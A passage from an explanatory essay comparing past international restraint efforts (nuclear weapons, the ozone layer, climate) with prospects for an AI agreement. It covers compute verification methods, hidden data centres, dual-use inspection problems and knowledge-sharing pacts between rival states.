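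Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the commission in June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and settle the controls later. Neither would go first, because the other might not follow. The commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Three weeks later the CIA, which hadn't yet learned of the test, still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one.

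Historians disagree about whether any plan could have worked. Some blame Baruch's terms, which would have let the United States keep its monopoly during the transition while the Soviet Union lost its veto. Others think Stalin, who had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, would have rejected any deal that left him without a bomb. On either account, more evidence about the danger would have made little difference.

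The United States and the Soviet Union did reach a smaller agreement in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how they failed to ban all nuclear tests, partly because the Soviet Union would accept only three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no scientific calculation showed that seven inspections were enough and three too few. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which could mostly be detected from outside the testing country, but it left out underground tests.

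### Why countries agreed to protect the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best-known case in which scientific evidence led governments to act together. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, agreeing to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

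When governments signed the treaty, scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed that governments had acted before they had proof.

Restraint was also unusually cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the agreement would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Even if these estimates were far too high, the United States did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

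Many other countries had less to gain, so the agreement gave them further reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, so those countries lost more of their export market as membership grew. In 1990 richer members created a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within two years. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

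Scholars disagree about how much the evidence mattered. Peter Haas gave much of the credit to a network of scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem. Scott Barrett, the economist who later helped run the climate threshold experiments, emphasised costs, benefits and trade penalties. The two explanations are compatible, since the American government learned from scientists that restraint was in its own interest.

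### Why climate policy has been slower

Climate science is at least as strong as ozone science was in 1987. More than 150 governments signed a treaty in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%.

Replacing fossil fuels meant rebuilding most of the energy system, whereas replacing CFCs affected a few industries. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, including people not yet born. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from binding cuts, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it but withdrew when it was going to miss its target, and faced no penalty. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement,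 each country chooses its own target.

Some researchers think the fear that others will benefit without contributing explains less than this suggests. In 2020 Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that governments often adopt or abandon climate policies without waiting for others to act, and that the main conflict is at home, between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose. Fossil fuel companies have had strong reasons to misrepresent what they know. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company emphasised doubt in public.

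Much of the recent progress has come from lower costs. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and many countries now build solar power because it is cheap. Evidence about the danger contributed indirectly, by persuading governments to subsidise solar power when it was still expensive.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

Three attempts at restraint are too few to prove which conditions matter, but they help to show where AI is in a weak position:

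| Condition | Atomic weapons, 1946 | Ozone | Climate | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A clear line to stay behind** | Yes, no bombs | Agreed limits on CFCs | Temperature goals | No agreed line |
| **Cheap restraint** | No | Yes | Not at first | No |
| **Ways to check** | Only with intrusive access | Yes | Mostly | Mainly for large data centres |
| **Penalties for cheating or staying out** | Disputed | Trade bans | Few | None agreed |
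| **Harm falls on those who decide** | Yes | Partly | Mostly on others | Yes in a global catastrophe |

The most important condition for restraint seems to have been that countries had little to give up. Emissions have been fairly easy to verify, but that didn't make countries cut them. Leaders in 1946 knew that a nuclear war could destroy their own countries, but they still didn't reach an agreement. Knowing a natural threshold mattered less than the threshold experiments might suggest. The United States gained from each cut it made in CFCs, even though nobody knew of a safe level that countries had to stay below.

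AI has no cheap substitute like the one for CFCs, so companies and governments still have a lot to lose by slowing down. Better safety methods could reduce that loss by making a safe model almost as quick to build as a dangerous one. Narrower AI tools might also help if they could provide most of the medical and economic benefits without the same risks.

Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could punish anyone who breaks an agreement by refusing to supply them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company makes almost all advanced logic chips, one makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three make the high-bandwidth memory they need. These companies are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, so the threat would work much better against China than against America. China could respond by restricting rare-earth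 metals, as it did in 2025.

### Can anyone check an AI agreement?

An agreement between states would probably limit or monitor computing power, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. A state could cheat by hiding a data centre or by lying about what it does in a declared one.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to catch such cheating:

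- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

A state could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spies fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can threaten its staff. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Combining several imperfect methods would still help. If three methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, at least one would catch it about 66% of the time. In the earlier arms example, a 37.5% chance of detection was enough when the gain from cheating was moderate.

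Researchers have begun testing parts of such a system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, but doesn't cover chips a state hasn't declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying methods on export controls first, which would be useful even if no treaty followed.

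Inspectors could do some of this work already. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

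Hidden data centres are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, looking only for large sites, had located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions still have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

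A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which California's 2025 AI safety law applies. If better algorithms let developers build the same model with a tenth of the computing, the site could train it in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searches for hidden chips to fail before monitoring of declared chips does. Tracking every new chip from the factory would help, but only if it started before too many had disappeared.

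### Is software harder to check than missiles?

Many people doubt that lessons from arms control apply to AI at all. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, whereas a data centre may serve customers and train a military model on the same day. Once trained, the model is a file that its owner can copy, so no inspector can be sure that every copy is gone.

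Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is harder when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, because inspectors need to see more to tell them apart. It is also harder when the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy, because inspections expose more secrets. Daley places AI between missiles and biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large training runs are easy to notice, but an inspector who learns exactly what the chips are doing may also learn how a company builds its best models.

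Better analysis can also make states less willing to share information. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technologies that improve monitoring also improve espionage. Daley describes a possible cycle in which a state that fears what AI could infer from its data shares less, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement demand more intrusive checks.

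Daley wants systems that can confirm a state is keeping an agreement without exposing anything else, and that show the inspected state what information has left its facilities. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government. Inspectors could also discover a forbidden training run too late to prevent the violation, after someone has already copied the model.

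These objections are strong against a treaty that tries to control everything AI can do, but weaker against a narrow one. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs but could continue them. This would reduce the fear of being surprised. Both countries would want such an agreement only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, because a country that expected to stay ahead would want to keep its progress secret.

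### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose another kind of deal in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The side that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

Sharing knowledge can keep a rival out of a race when payment would fail. Suppose a leader is two years ahead and offers its rival 5 a year to stay out. The lead grows by a year for every year the rival waits, and once it reaches four years, the rival can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee receiving only two payments, worth 10 in total, so it will refuse if it expects 12 from racing. But if the leader shares enough knowledge to keep the gap at two years, the rival can always threaten to race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its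 word.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead has no reason to share because it has little to fear, while a rival that has almost caught up may prefer its chance of winning to the pact. The pact doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

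The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 included a similar exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained help with nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. American promises to defend allies also discouraged some countries from building one, so the treaty can't take all the credit. Shared knowledge can also help someone cheat. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. (India had not signed the treaty.)

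This risk is greater with AI because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a military one. Sharing safety research would be less risky, but it might not be valuable enough to persuade a rival to stay behind. The American government currently restricts China's access to advanced chips rather than offering to share technology. If the leading American and Chinese models are as close as some measures suggest, the gap may also be too small for such a pact.

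Governments must also want a deal before any of these methods can help. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about nuclear weapons, and neither side currently seems open to a nuclear deal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It also suggests that agreements about AI's role in nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons.

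That willingness can appear suddenly, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis, and preparation would then matter a great deal. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used them in the 1996 treaty that banned all nuclear tests. AI is changing too fast for researchers to wait until governments want an agreement before working on ways to verify compliance.
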